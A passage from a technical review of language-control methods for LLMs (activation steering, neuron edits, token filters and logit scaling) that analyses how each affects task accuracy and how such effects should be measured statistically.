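Dutta and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report flips as well as accuracy. They found that compressed models with many flips also wrote worse free-form replies. Kübler and colleagues object that flips alone can't show a loss, since harmless re-runs cause them too. They tested two ways of storing Llama 3.1 8B's numbers in 8 bits. One flipped 8.7% of answers with no loss of accuracy, and the other flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points. A steering vector that flips 10% of answers has disturbed the model even if accuracy hasn't changed, but accuracy has fallen only if there are more newly wrong answers than newly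 right ones.

### Many languages, few independent questions

Translating a test into 14 languages gives less information than writing 14 times as many questions, because a chemistry question that is hard in German is probably hard in Thai as well. Miller therefore treats all translations of a question as one cluster. In a real evaluation on MGSM, a set of translated school maths problems, the 2,500 questions formed 250 clusters. The standard error was 1.62 points with clustering and 0.86 without it, so the 2,500 answers gave only as much information as about 700 independent ones.

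The same problem can affect the difference between two runs if an intervention tends to change the answers to the same questions in every language. Suppose again that 3% of answers turn wrong and 3% turn right, this time across all 14 languages of MMMLU. If the changes are independent, the interval for the average change is ±0.1 points. If the same questions change in the same way in every language, it is ±0.4 points, the same as for one language. The actual interval is probably between these two. A researcher can estimate it by repeatedly resampling questions, keeping all translations of each question together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases.

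Testing each language separately also makes false alarms more likely. With a 5% false-alarm rate in each of 14 languages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% if the tests are independent. That chance is usually lower when the results are correlated, but the expected number of false alarms stays the same. A study of four models at three steering strengths in 14 languages would involve 168 tests and produce about eight false alarms on average, even if steering did no harm.

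The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 14 languages, the threshold for each test becomes 0.36%, which makes real losses harder to detect. With 6% of answers changing, the smallest significant loss in one language rises from 0.4 to 0.6 points. Holm's method, which *NOLLI* uses, is somewhat less strict. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from many tasks into one decision, but all three treat the tasks as independent, so they need adapting for translations.

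A researcher who wants to show that no language lost more than one point has the opposite problem. Every language must pass its own non-inferiority test, so the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. But if each test has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all 14 will pass only 4% of the time, even when the intervention is harmless.

### Do studies of language control report intervals?

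Kübler and colleagues provide a script that does these calculations for a widely used evaluation program, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) does them for paired and clustered comparisons. Yet four prominent studies of language control report no confidence intervals in their main accuracy tables.

Sterz and colleagues report standard errors for their average summarisation scores but not for MMLU, where steering changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. A difference that small could be chance or a slight loss, depending on how many answers flipped. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that its token filter doesn't harm task performance, but gives neither a margin nor a significance test.

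Choo and colleagues also omit intervals, but their detailed results give a rough idea of the noise. They list scores for the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B four times, once beside each target language. The English tests should be the same each time, yet the model's scores range from 25.3% to 28.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and from 78.0% to 79.6% on the 1,209 maths problems of GSM8K. The most likely explanation is variation between runs. Choo and colleagues' method appears to raise this model's average GPQA-Diamond score by 1.8 points, which is less than the 3-point spread in the unmodified model's scores.

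Clustering matters most for *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models made to reason in chosen languages. Its benchmark has 370 questions, each in 11 languages, and the hardest part is 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 20% of the AIME answers switching between right and wrong, the interval for the average change would be ±3.4 points if the switches were independent across languages, and ±11.3 points if each problem's result changed the same way in every language. Five of the six reported AIME losses exceed 3.4 points, but only three exceed 11.3.

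## Does steering a model's internal activations lower its accuracy?

The effect of activation steering has ranged from no measurable loss of accuracy to the loss of every correct answer, depending on the vector, its strength and the layers it is applied to. The method with the most direct evidence on MMLU is ReCoVeR, by Sterz and colleagues. It barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's scores when the model only had to pick a letter, but lowered them by about three points when the model had to write its answers.

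### How ReCoVeR builds a language vector

The method starts from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. Since the German and French sentences mean the same thing, Sterz and colleagues assume that any difference between their activations comes mainly from the language. At each layer, they average the activations over the tokens of a sentence and then over all the sentences in a language l:

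v(l) = average activation for language l

This average still contains the content of the sentences. To estimate that content, they average over all the languages, and then subtract the result:

c = average of v(l) over all languages

r(l) = v(l) − c

The language vector is r(l). They divide it by its length, |r(l)|, so that the steering strength α alone sets the size of the push. If the prompt and the answer should be in the same language, each activation h becomes:

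h′ = h + α · r(target) / |r(target)|

If the prompt is in a different language, they also steer away from that source language:

h′ = h + α · (r(target) − r(source)) / |r(target) − r(source)|

They do this at every layer and for every token except the first, which marks the start of the text. In most settings they then rescale h′ to the length of h, so that steering changes only the activation's direction.

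An invented example with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic (Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096).

| Language | Average activation v | Language vector r |
|---|---|---|
| German | (5, 3) | (2, 0) |
| French | (3, 5) | (0, 2) |
| Thai | (1, 1) | (−2, −2) |
| Mean of the three, c | (3, 3) | |

With a strength of 0.2, steering a German conversation towards German adds (0.2, 0) to each activation. For a French prompt that needs a German answer, the difference between the vectors is (2, −2). Dividing this by its length, 2.83, and multiplying by 0.2 gives (0.14, −0.14), which steering adds to each activation. The content average c cancels out of the difference, because (v(German) − c) − (v(French) − c) = v(German) − v(French). The choice of languages to average over therefore matters only when the prompt and answer share a language.

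The assumption behind the method could fail for languages the model handles poorly. If Llama handles Swahili poorly, the average of its activations on Swahili sentences may encode that weakness along with the language, and adding this average could lower the model's accuracy as well as shift its output toward Swahili.

Sterz and colleagues chose the steering strength using 600 machine-translated prompts, separate from the test questions. They looked for a high pass rate, counted by line, and rejected any setting that produced unreadable text. They chose 0.05 within one language and 0.2 across languages for Llama 3.1 8B, and 2 and 1, respectively, for Qwen 2.5 7B. They didn't use accuracy to choose the strength, so the choice should not have biased the accuracy results much.

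They compared ReCoVeR with LSI (language steering at inference), an earlier method that changes only part of each activation. LSI trains a simple classifier to recognise languages from activations and keeps the dimensions that help it most. It then measures how those dimensions change when the prompt includes an example in the target language, and adds the average change, multiplied by a strength γ:

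h′ = h + γ · (average change in the selected dimensions)

Sterz and colleagues suspect that changing only some dimensions does more damage than changing all of them, because it may create combinations of values that the later layers never receive in normal use. They didn't test this explanation directly. But when they tried LSI on Gemma 2 2B at the strengths used in the original LSI paper, the model collapsed, and they had to reduce γ to 0.01.

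### Picking a letter and writing an answer

For the MMLU test, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions in five languages and output only the option letter.

| Language | Without steering | With ReCoVeR | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.8% | 52.8% | 0.0 |
| Spanish | 55.3% | 54.9% | −0.4 |
| Indonesian | 50.2% | 50.2% | 0.0 |
| Swahili | 38.3% | 38.6% | +0.3 |
| Chinese | 51.3% | 51.5% | +0.2 |

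The changes almost exactly cancel, and Swahili shows no sign of the problem suggested above. This is decent evidence that ReCoVeR doesn't stop the model from recognising the right option, but weaker evidence about anything the model has to write. The steering may also have been very gentle. Sterz and colleagues don't state which strength they used on MMLU, but if they used their same-language setting for Llama, the steering was a quarter as strong as when they made the model answer in a different language from the prompt.

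MultiQ is a set of open questions that require written answers. In the same-language test, the model answered in German, English, French, Turkish and Chinese, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The scores are joint accuracy. ReCoVeR+ adds a small trained component to ReCoVeR.

| Model | Without steering | LSI | ReCoVeR | ReCoVeR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 52.8% | 61.3% | 62.1% |
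| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.8% | 51.0% | 62.7% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.5% | 34.8% | 38.3% | 47.4% |

LSI clearly harmed Llama. The model wrote in the right language slightly more often, with its pass rate rising from 94.5% to 95.7% of lines, but it gave far fewer correct answers. Without steering, its task accuracy was at least 64.4%, because task accuracy can't be lower than joint accuracy. With LSI, only about 4.3% of the output was in the wrong language, so even if all of that was correct, task accuracy was at most about 57%. LSI therefore lowered task accuracy by roughly 7 points or more.

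ReCoVeR's 3.1-point loss on Llama is less certain. The pass rate fell by 0.7 points, which probably explains less than a point of the loss, and chance could explain more. Each language's scores move in steps of half a point, which implies 200 questions per language. If a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong, the 95% interval for the loss would be about ±2.8 points assuming the switches were independent across languages, or ±6.2 points assuming the same questions switched in every language. Accuracy fell most in English, from 67.0% to 60.5%, and rose by one point in Chinese.

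The same model, steered with the same method, shows no loss on MMLU and a probable loss on MultiQ. This may be because MultiQ requires written answers, while MMLU requires only a single letter. A language vector acts on every token of a written answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can accumulate. But the two tests also differ in their questions, their scoring and possibly their steering strength, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of writing. Running MMLU again with written answers would settle the question. Running LSI on the letter-only version would also help. If LSI, which lowered MultiQ scores by at least 7 points, left MMLU scores unchanged, that would show directly that the letter-only test fails to detect the damage.

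The other two models did better. With ReCoVeR, Qwen's average score rose by 0.9 points and Gemma's fell by 0.2, both well within what chance could produce. Qwen's scores in individual languages changed much more, rising by 9 points in English and French and by 3 in Turkish, but falling by 7.5 in German and 9 in Chinese.

The gains from ReCoVeR+ are larger, at 4.7 points for Qwen and 8.9 for Gemma, but ReCoVeR+ is partly fine-tuning. Sterz and colleagues took 4,400 prompts and answers from an instruction-tuning dataset, translated them with GPT-4o, and trained a small add-on that takes in the activation and the language vectors and outputs a correction. This training might have taught Gemma to answer questions better, regardless of the language. Training the same add-on without the language vectors would show how much the vectors contribute.

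Steering has more room to improve results when the prompt is in one language and the answer should be in another. In this setting, ReCoVeR raised Llama's average joint accuracy from 16.6% to 25.4%, although it fell for some languages.

### Language neurons

A researcher can also overwrite individual neurons, the single numbers inside a layer, instead of adding a vector. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested this on four chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They ranked every neuron by how well its activity alone distinguished the target language from the others, and selected the 1,000 at each end of the ranking. While the model ran, they set each of these neurons to its median value on target-language text.

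Earlier work had shown that steering could change a model's language when the prompt didn't specify one. When Xie and colleagues named the target language in the prompt, as a user would, the benefit mostly disappeared. They report that the share of responses in the wrong language fell by only 0.83% on average, and that ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose by 0.1%. A plain average of the 48 changes they list gives a larger fall of about 2.5 points. Both averages combine very different results. For BLOOMZ, an older multilingual model, the share of wrong-language responses to Japanese questions fell from 72% to 25%. When the same model summarised Indonesian news, the share rose from 13% to 34%, and ROUGE-L fell from 0.19 to 0.14.

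Xie and colleagues then compared the meaning of each Japanese answer with the reference before and after the intervention, using a measure that works across languages. For Llama 3 8B, 19% of the answers moved closer to the reference and 18% moved further away. Only 16% of the answers changed language, so at least 21% must have changed in content without changing language.

This resembles the answer flips that Dutta and colleagues found in compressed models. It also means that a language-control intervention can fail to control the output language and still alter what the model writes. Xie and colleagues found that the intervention usually raised the probability of target-language tokens, but not enough to make them the most probable.

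### Sparse-autoencoder features

These side effects may occur because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to separate them. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands, and some of these features respond to just one language. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, searched for such features with 1,000 sentences in six languages. They scored each feature by its typical activity in one language minus its average activity in the other five. To steer, they added the direction of one feature at one layer, using the score as the strength.

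In the first experiment, three models translated English sentences. The prompt named the target language in the prompted version but not in the steered version, where only the feature indicated which language to use. Steering outperformed the language-neuron method in every case. With Llama 3.1 8B and French as the target, steering produced French 99% of the time, almost as often as prompting did. But BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, was 22.6 for steering and 44.0 for prompting.

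Zwirner and colleagues attribute the gap to extra text after the translation. The steered model usually translated the sentence correctly and then kept going, sometimes with another made-up English sentence and sometimes with an endless string of "2.2.2.2". Extra text lowers BLEU even if the translation is good. Some translations were also flawed. One German example opens with "Auf Montag", a word-for-word rendering of "On Monday", instead of "Am Montag".

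A second experiment comes closer to testing accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B received a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. GPT-4 judged the answers to 100 questions per language.

| Target language | Method | Answers in target language | Joint accuracy | Correct among answers in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Prompt | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
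| German | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Prompt | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Prompt | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

The fourth column evidently reports joint accuracy, the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language. Zwirner and colleagues call it "overall accuracy" and define it as the share of all answers that were correct, but in nearly every row it equals the third column multiplied by the fifth. Combining steering with a prompt scores far higher on this measure than either alone. A Spanish speaker would get more than three times as many usable answers from the combination as from the prompt alone.

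The table can't show whether steering made the model less accurate, because the results omit correct answers in English. The last column comes closest, with steering alone scoring 4 to 7 points below prompting. But the prompted Chinese score is based on only 20 answers, 13 of them correct, so its 95% interval is about ±21 points. Those 20 questions may also have been unusually easy. The steering scores are slightly inflated too, because Zwirner and colleagues tried three features per language and reported whichever did best on the same questions.

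### When steering breaks the model

A study from August 2026 measured task accuracy directly, at two strengths. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, builds a vector for one pair of languages at a time. He collects activations for thousands of parallel sentences, finds the main directions along which they vary, and keeps the one that best separates the two languages. The steering formula is:

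h′ = h + α · Δ · d

Here d is the direction and Δ is the average distance along it between English and Chinese activations. A strength of 1 therefore moves a typical English activation to where a typical Chinese one is, and a strength of 3 moves it three times as far.

Srivastav tried to make Qwen 3.5 2B reason in Chinese while answering questions in English. The model answered 200 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, and wrote out some reasoning before each answer.

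| Condition | Replies with Chinese reasoning | Replies with a valid final answer | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language control | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Prompt only | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Moderate steering lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 11.5 points. Most of the loss came from replies that never reached a valid answer. Of the 174 that did, 92.5% were correct, about the same as without steering. Srivastav interprets this as a failure of formatting more than of reasoning. That is plausible, but the 26 questions without valid answers may have been harder, and a pupil who gets no answer is still worse off.

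Nearly all of the prompt-only replies had a valid answer, but only 86% of those answers were correct. Asking for Chinese therefore seems to have made the model reason worse, while steering it into Chinese made it fail to finish its replies. The 5-point difference in accuracy between the two methods is not significant with 200 questions, and steering produced much more Chinese.

With strong steering, every reply was in Chinese, and not one answered the question.

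A simple calculation suggests why the damage can go from mild to total. Srivastav measures the size of a push relative to the original activation:

ρ = |h′ − h| / |h|

Models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer uses them, so adding a language vector can shrink the original activation's contribution. If the added vector is at right angles to the original and ρ times as long, the original's contribution falls to 1/√(1 + ρ²) of its usual size. That is 98% at ρ = 0.2, 71% at ρ = 1 and 32% at ρ = 3. At ρ = 3, the layer's input is mostly the language vector, which is the same for every question. This is consistent with Srivastav's measurements, in which many effective settings used fairly small vectors and larger ones were more often unstable.

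The same value of α can produce very different values of ρ in different models and layers, so α is a poor guide to how strong an intervention is. ReCoVeR's same-language strength setting is 40 times higher for Qwen than for Llama, but it doesn't necessarily disturb Qwen 40 times as much. To compare methods fairly, researchers would need to report ρ alongside accuracy.

Steering can be weaker if the prompt also names the output language. When Sterz and colleagues removed that instruction, the best steering strength doubled, from 1 to 2 for Qwen and from 2 to 4 for Gemma. Srivastav found that Qwen 3.5 2B switched from English to Chinese 83% of the time with a prompt alone, 90% with steering alone, and 95% with both. Stronger steering doesn't always harm the output. When Zwirner and colleagues increased the steering strength by half, translations were in the right language more often and BLEU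 rose slightly. Halving the original strength sharply lowered both scores.

### Which layers to steer

Srivastav tried the same kind of vector at different depths in seven open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, generating about 1.3 million replies. Strong steering in the late layers caused some form of failure in all 20 combinations of model and steering direction that he tested at every depth. Replies typically became repetitive and used a narrower range of words when the steering was applied from about three-quarters of the way through the model. A model that keeps repeating one Chinese phrase still counts as writing Chinese, so some of the highest language-control scores came from settings where the model's output had begun to break down.

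Adding random vectors of the same size rarely changed the language. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B, steering towards Chinese made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction. The steering vector therefore encodes language, though it may encode other things too. Srivastav used a language model to check 18 replies that had switched from Chinese to English without becoming repetitive. By its assessment, 13 kept the facts of the unsteered reply and two contradicted it.

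One published example concerns a Chinese news item about Bob Dylan's 2016 Nobel Prize. Without steering, the model replied in Chinese that Dylan had won. With steering at layer 18, it replied in fluent English that he had never won the prize. The same layer and strength had almost eliminated Chinese characters from the model's output, so this looked like one of the best settings when judged by language alone.

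Steering away from English, which most users of language control need, also works over a narrower range of layers and strengths. Srivastav measured the share of replies, across all layers and strengths, that were mostly in the target language and not too repetitive. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 36.5% when steering from Chinese to English and 13.7% in the other direction. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the figures were 82.5% and 6.6%. A strength that is safe when steering to English could therefore be harmful when steering to Chinese.

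Researchers disagree about which layers to steer. Sterz and colleagues steered every layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, then tried leaving out one layer at a time. The pass rate dropped most when they left out either of the first two layers. It also dropped when they left out some of the last ones, but the middle layers mattered less. They suggest that reasoning happens in the middle layers, in a form close to English. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, chose to steer the middle layer for almost the same reason. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, translations of a sentence had an average similarity of 0.92 in the middle layer, 0.59 in the first and 0.38 in the last. Since the shared meaning is most visible in the middle layer, they isolate the language-specific information that remains there and change it only at that layer. Zwirner and colleagues got their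 best results from steering late layers, except for Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B.

These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a small push at every layer is a different intervention from a larger one at a single layer. Srivastav also found that the best layers varied with the model, the pair of languages and the direction of steering. Sterz and colleagues' layer test measured only the pass rate. If the middle layers do the reasoning and contribute little to language control, steering only the other layers might preserve accuracy with little loss of language control. Repeating the test on questions with known answers would be an easy way to check this.

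### A case where steering raises accuracy

In Kirtane and Huang's experiments, language vectors improved models' accuracy in mathematics. The prompt contained several worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. Kirtane and Huang subtracted the average activation for English text from the average for the same text in the question's language, then added the difference to the model's activations at one layer. On MGSM, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 61.0% to 65.9%. Swahili rose from 56.0% to 65.5% and German from 66.7% to 75.0%, while Spanish fell by one question out of 84. Across three random seeds, the average gain was 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 7.8. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B each gained nearly 3 points.

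Kirtane and Huang were trying to help a model apply English examples to questions in other languages, such as Swahili, not to change the language of its answers. The worked examples kept their reasoning in English throughout. Giving the model examples with questions in the target language worked better than steering, averaging 68.2% across languages. Having the model translate the English examples first worked only slightly better than steering, at 66.1%, and took an extra 324 tokens per question. Steering seems to provide much of the benefit of translation without the need to translate.

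They also tuned the method for accuracy, whereas someone who needs an answer in Swahili has to steer the model strongly enough to get Swahili, even if its arithmetic becomes less accurate.

Still, the result shows that adding a language vector doesn't always damage reasoning. It also suggests that where the vector is added matters. Kirtane and Huang got their best average by steering only the worked examples and not the question, whereas ReCoVeR steers nearly every token. Lopo and colleagues' method can steer the prompt, the reply or both, so a researcher could use it to compare the accuracy of all three. An even more limited approach would be to intervene only where the model is about to switch to the wrong language, which would leave most of the reply alone. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion* (2025) found that targeted interventions at those points substantially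 reduced confusion.

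## Does blocking or down-weighting wrong-language tokens lower accuracy?

In published tests, a token filter that acts only when the model is about to switch to another language changed accuracy by about a point or less. Filters that restricted the whole chain of reasoning to the question's language or script had effects ranging from a small gain to a 30-point loss.

### How a filter changes the choice of token

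At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^z(i) / (sum of e^z(j) over all tokens j)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i. The software then picks a token, often from a shortlist of the top candidates. To ban a token, a filter sets its logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Softmax then rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

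P′(i) = P(i) / (total probability of the allowed tokens)

Boosting target-language tokens is gentler than blocking other tokens. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* adds a fixed amount α to their logits, which multiplies their odds against all other tokens by e^α.

Suppose a user asks in Russian for the capital of Australia, and the model is about to name a city. This example uses invented figures and treats each city name as one token.

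| Next token | No filter | Chinese banned | Russian boosted (α = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Канберра (Canberra, in Russian) | 30% | 60% | 54% |
| Сидней (Sydney, in Russian) | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| 堪培拉 (Canberra, in Chinese) | 40% | 0% | 8% |
| 悉尼 (Sydney, in Chinese) | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| **Canberra in Russian (joint accuracy)** | 30% | 60% | 54% |
| **Canberra in either language (task accuracy)** | 70% | 60% | 62% |

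The ban doubles joint accuracy but lowers task accuracy by 10 points. The ratio between the two Russian names stays at 3 to 2 throughout. The loss arises because the Chinese names favoured Canberra by 4 to 1, and the ban throws them away. For a single choice like this one:

change in task accuracy = probability banned × (accuracy of allowed tokens − accuracy of banned tokens)

In the example, that is 0.5 × (60% − 80%), or −10 points. A ban therefore has little effect on accuracy if the model would rarely use the wrong language anyway, or if it is equally accurate in both languages. The formula is only a guide for longer answers, because changing one token also affects everything after it.

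In *(G)I-DLE*, Lee (2025) blocked Chinese, Japanese and Russian characters in four Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o score their answers to 90 open questions about Korea from 1 to 5. This plain ban raised the average score at every model size, by 0.02 to 0.18. Lee argues that a plain ban distorts the probabilities, and also tested a filter that rescales them with a different formula. That formula is equivalent to the rescaling softmax already does, so the two filters should behave identically, and the difference of up to 0.07 between their scores gives a rough idea of the noise. The results are mild evidence that the ban did no harm, though GPT-4o scored fluency together with logic, so cleaner Korean could have made up for a factual error.

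### Filtering only where confusion is likely

The Language Confusion Gate, by Zhang and colleagues, is a small network that reads the model's final activations before each token. It predicts which of four token families may come next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, or everything else, such as Thai and Arabic. It blocks a family only if the model could otherwise sample a token from that family at that step.

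To train the gate without human labels, Zhang and colleagues used the model's own top candidates on about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages. They first divided each token's logit by the length of its vector in the output layer, because longer vectors can produce higher logits and Chinese and Latin tokens often have long ones. In a Hebrew translation by Qwen3 8B shown on their conference poster, a Chinese word was the top candidate at 26% before this correction. Afterwards, the top ten candidates were all Hebrew.

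Three rules limit what the gate bans. It never bans symbols or the "everything else" family, it always allows the family of the preceding word, and it does nothing if none of the model's top candidates belongs to a family the gate predicted.

Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions, in Arabic, Hebrew, Greek, Russian and Vietnamese.

| Model | Replies containing Chinese or Japanese characters | Accuracy | Change, points |
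|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 2.21% → 0.11% | 71.12% → 70.83% | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87% → 0.07% | 46.12% → 46.34% | +0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 64.95% → 65.75% | +0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.67% → 0.18% | 61.43% → 61.76% | +0.33 |

Gemma gained the most even though it had no Chinese or Japanese to remove, so changes of this size are probably due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 2,750 questions. If 6% of answers on a test that size switched between right and wrong, the 95% interval for each change would be about ±0.9 points.

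These results match the formula's prediction above, because the banned tokens held very little probability overall. According to Zhang and colleagues' slides, the gate acts on only 0.33–0.38% of tokens, or about one in a 300-token answer. The test therefore shows that occasional corrections barely lower accuracy, but it doesn't show what happens when a model would otherwise write most of its answer in another language.

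Zhang and colleagues also argue that the model can usually produce the right continuation, because a token in the right language was among Qwen3 8B's top three at 99.3% of the points where it was at risk of language confusion. But a token in the right language can still have the wrong meaning, like the Russian word for Sydney, which is also in the top three in the invented example.

The results for programming are a little less reassuring. Three models wrote Python programs from instructions in Arabic and Hebrew, with ten attempts at each problem. With the gate, the share of correct programs fell from 67.9% to 67.2% for Qwen3 8B and from 80.6% to 79.4% for Qwen3 30B, and rose from 59.9% to 60.2% for gpt-oss-20b. Judging by the percentages, each model made 1,600 attempts. Only two of Qwen3 30B's attempts without the gate contained Chinese or Japanese characters, yet the model wrote 18 fewer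 correct programs with it, so correcting those two replies can't explain the drop. The drop may be chance, or the gate may have banned useful tokens in replies that would have been fine without it.

### Scaling down a language permanently

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothie-Qwen*, take the opposite approach and edit the model once, before anyone uses it. They find every token that contains Chinese characters, 26,153 of the 151,643 in Qwen's vocabulary, and multiply its output weights by a factor S:

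S = 1 − (1 − m) × log(1 + (s − 1) × r) / log(s)

The risk score r runs from 0 to 1 and is 1 for a Chinese token. The setting m is the lowest allowed factor, and s controls how fast the penalty grows with risk. At the recommended settings, m = 0.5 and s = 10, the edit halves the logits of Chinese tokens.

Halving a logit of 10 divides the token's odds by about 150, and halving a logit of 20 divides them by about 22,000. So the penalty is heaviest when Chinese tokens have the highest logits, including when the user asked for Chinese. Halving a negative logit raises it, for example from −10 to −5, and makes the token more likely, but Ji and colleagues report that Chinese tokens overwhelmingly have positive logits.

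The method reportedly cuts unintended Chinese by over 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, but this result comes from prompts that explicitly asked, in Korean, for the Chinese translation of a word. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no Chinese, so a higher score here means the model more often failed to do what the user wanted. In the model's written answers to Korean exam questions, where Chinese would have been unintended, the scores were already 0.995 and 0.990 before the edit.

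The accuracy test used two subjects from KMMLU, a Korean counterpart of MMLU. Accuracy went from 71.5% to 71.0% in computer science and from 38.5% to 39.5% in industrial engineering. It then stayed the same at every strength, even when Ji and colleagues lowered m to 0.1. This stability is weak evidence that the model's abilities survived, because the edit doesn't change the logits of the option letters and so can hardly change which letter scores highest. Ji and colleagues also had the model write free-form answers in the same subjects, but measured only how much Chinese the answers contained. Marking those answers as right or wrong would have been a much better test of the model's abilities.

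The published examples show that the edit can suppress Chinese even when a user asks for it. When a user asked for the numbers 1 to 3 in Chinese, the edited model gave the pronunciations in Latin letters without the characters. When another asked for Python comments in Chinese, it wrote most of them in English. Ji and colleagues present such substitutions as intelligent adaptations, but they also list the inability to recognise legitimate requests as a limitation.

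### Restricting the whole chain of reasoning

Banning a language should lower accuracy most when the model relies heavily on it. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* with QwQ-32B-Preview, which often mixes Chinese and English as it reasons. On a Chinese translation of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, 77.4% of its responses switched language at least once, although only 4.3% of the tokens were not Chinese. Banning English words lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, a statistically significant drop.

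The model often switched to English for a technical term, such as "undefined" in an otherwise Chinese sentence about division by zero. "Undefined" is one token, while its two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. Li and colleagues acknowledge, though, that any hard restriction might reduce performance. A control that banned equally probable Chinese words would help separate the effect of losing English from the effect of restriction itself, much as a random vector does in steering.

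The same ban helped on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. Without a filter, the model answered 87.7% correctly when Li and colleagues asked in Chinese and 84.3% when they asked in English. It still tended to drift into English, and the ban kept it in Chinese, where it was more accurate.

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) restricted the script of the thinking trace but not that of the final answer. They gave logic puzzles to three reasoning models that had 14 to 70 billion parameters and were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average accuracy.

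| Language of the puzzle | No filter | Own script only | Latin script only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |

Keeping the reasoning trace in the puzzle's own script lowered accuracy by at most two points in five languages and by 30 points in Hindi. Wang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to reason in scripts that are rare in their training data. French and English share the Latin script, so a Latin-only filter lets the model work through a French puzzle in English. The 71% result for French is therefore weak evidence of how well the model reasons in French.

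### Selective and permanent filters compared

Li and colleagues also tried a selective filter. At individual points where the model switched language, or might have, they generated the rest of the answer with and without the switch. In the entrance exam data, about 76% of switches did not change whether the answer was right, 14% turned a wrong answer right, and 10% turned a right answer wrong. A permanent ban removes the helpful switches as well as the harmful ones.

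They trained a small network that used the model's activations to tell these cases apart and could block or force a language switch. Compared with no filter, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the exam problems, averaged over five data splits. The gains varied a lot between splits, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points, but the MATH500 result is still much better than the 5.6-point loss from the permanent ban. However, they trained the network for accuracy, and two-thirds of its interventions on the exam problems promoted English, so a user who needs a purely Chinese explanation can't use it.

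*Language-Aware Token Boosting* compared a constant boost with an adaptive one, which acts only when the best candidate tokens inside and outside the target language have similar probabilities. When Llama 3 8B wrote news summaries in eight languages, its summaries overlapped with the reference summaries about as much with either boost as with a strict prompt, or slightly more. Neither boost was clearly better than the other. But the facts in a summary come from the article, so this test can't show whether boosting affects the model's own knowledge.

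### Tokens that are hard to classify

All these filters depend on identifying a token's language, but many tokens belong to several languages. For example, "die" is an article in German and a verb in English. Wang and colleagues filtered by script because scripts don't share tokens, and the Language Confusion Gate does roughly the same. Neither can keep English out of an answer in Spanish or any other language written in the Latin alphabet. Eight of the 14 languages in MMMLU use that alphabet. The gate also never bans its "everything else" family, so it wouldn't have blocked the Ukrainian words that Choo and colleagues found in a Korean reply.

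Chinese and Japanese share thousands of characters. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) notes that the two are difficult to distinguish at the token level. dnotitia's *Smoothie Qwen*, a released version of Qwen3 8B with the permanent edit, scales down the main block of Chinese characters and the block that contains the Japanese full stop. The edit would therefore penalize much of the ordinary vocabulary needed to write Japanese.

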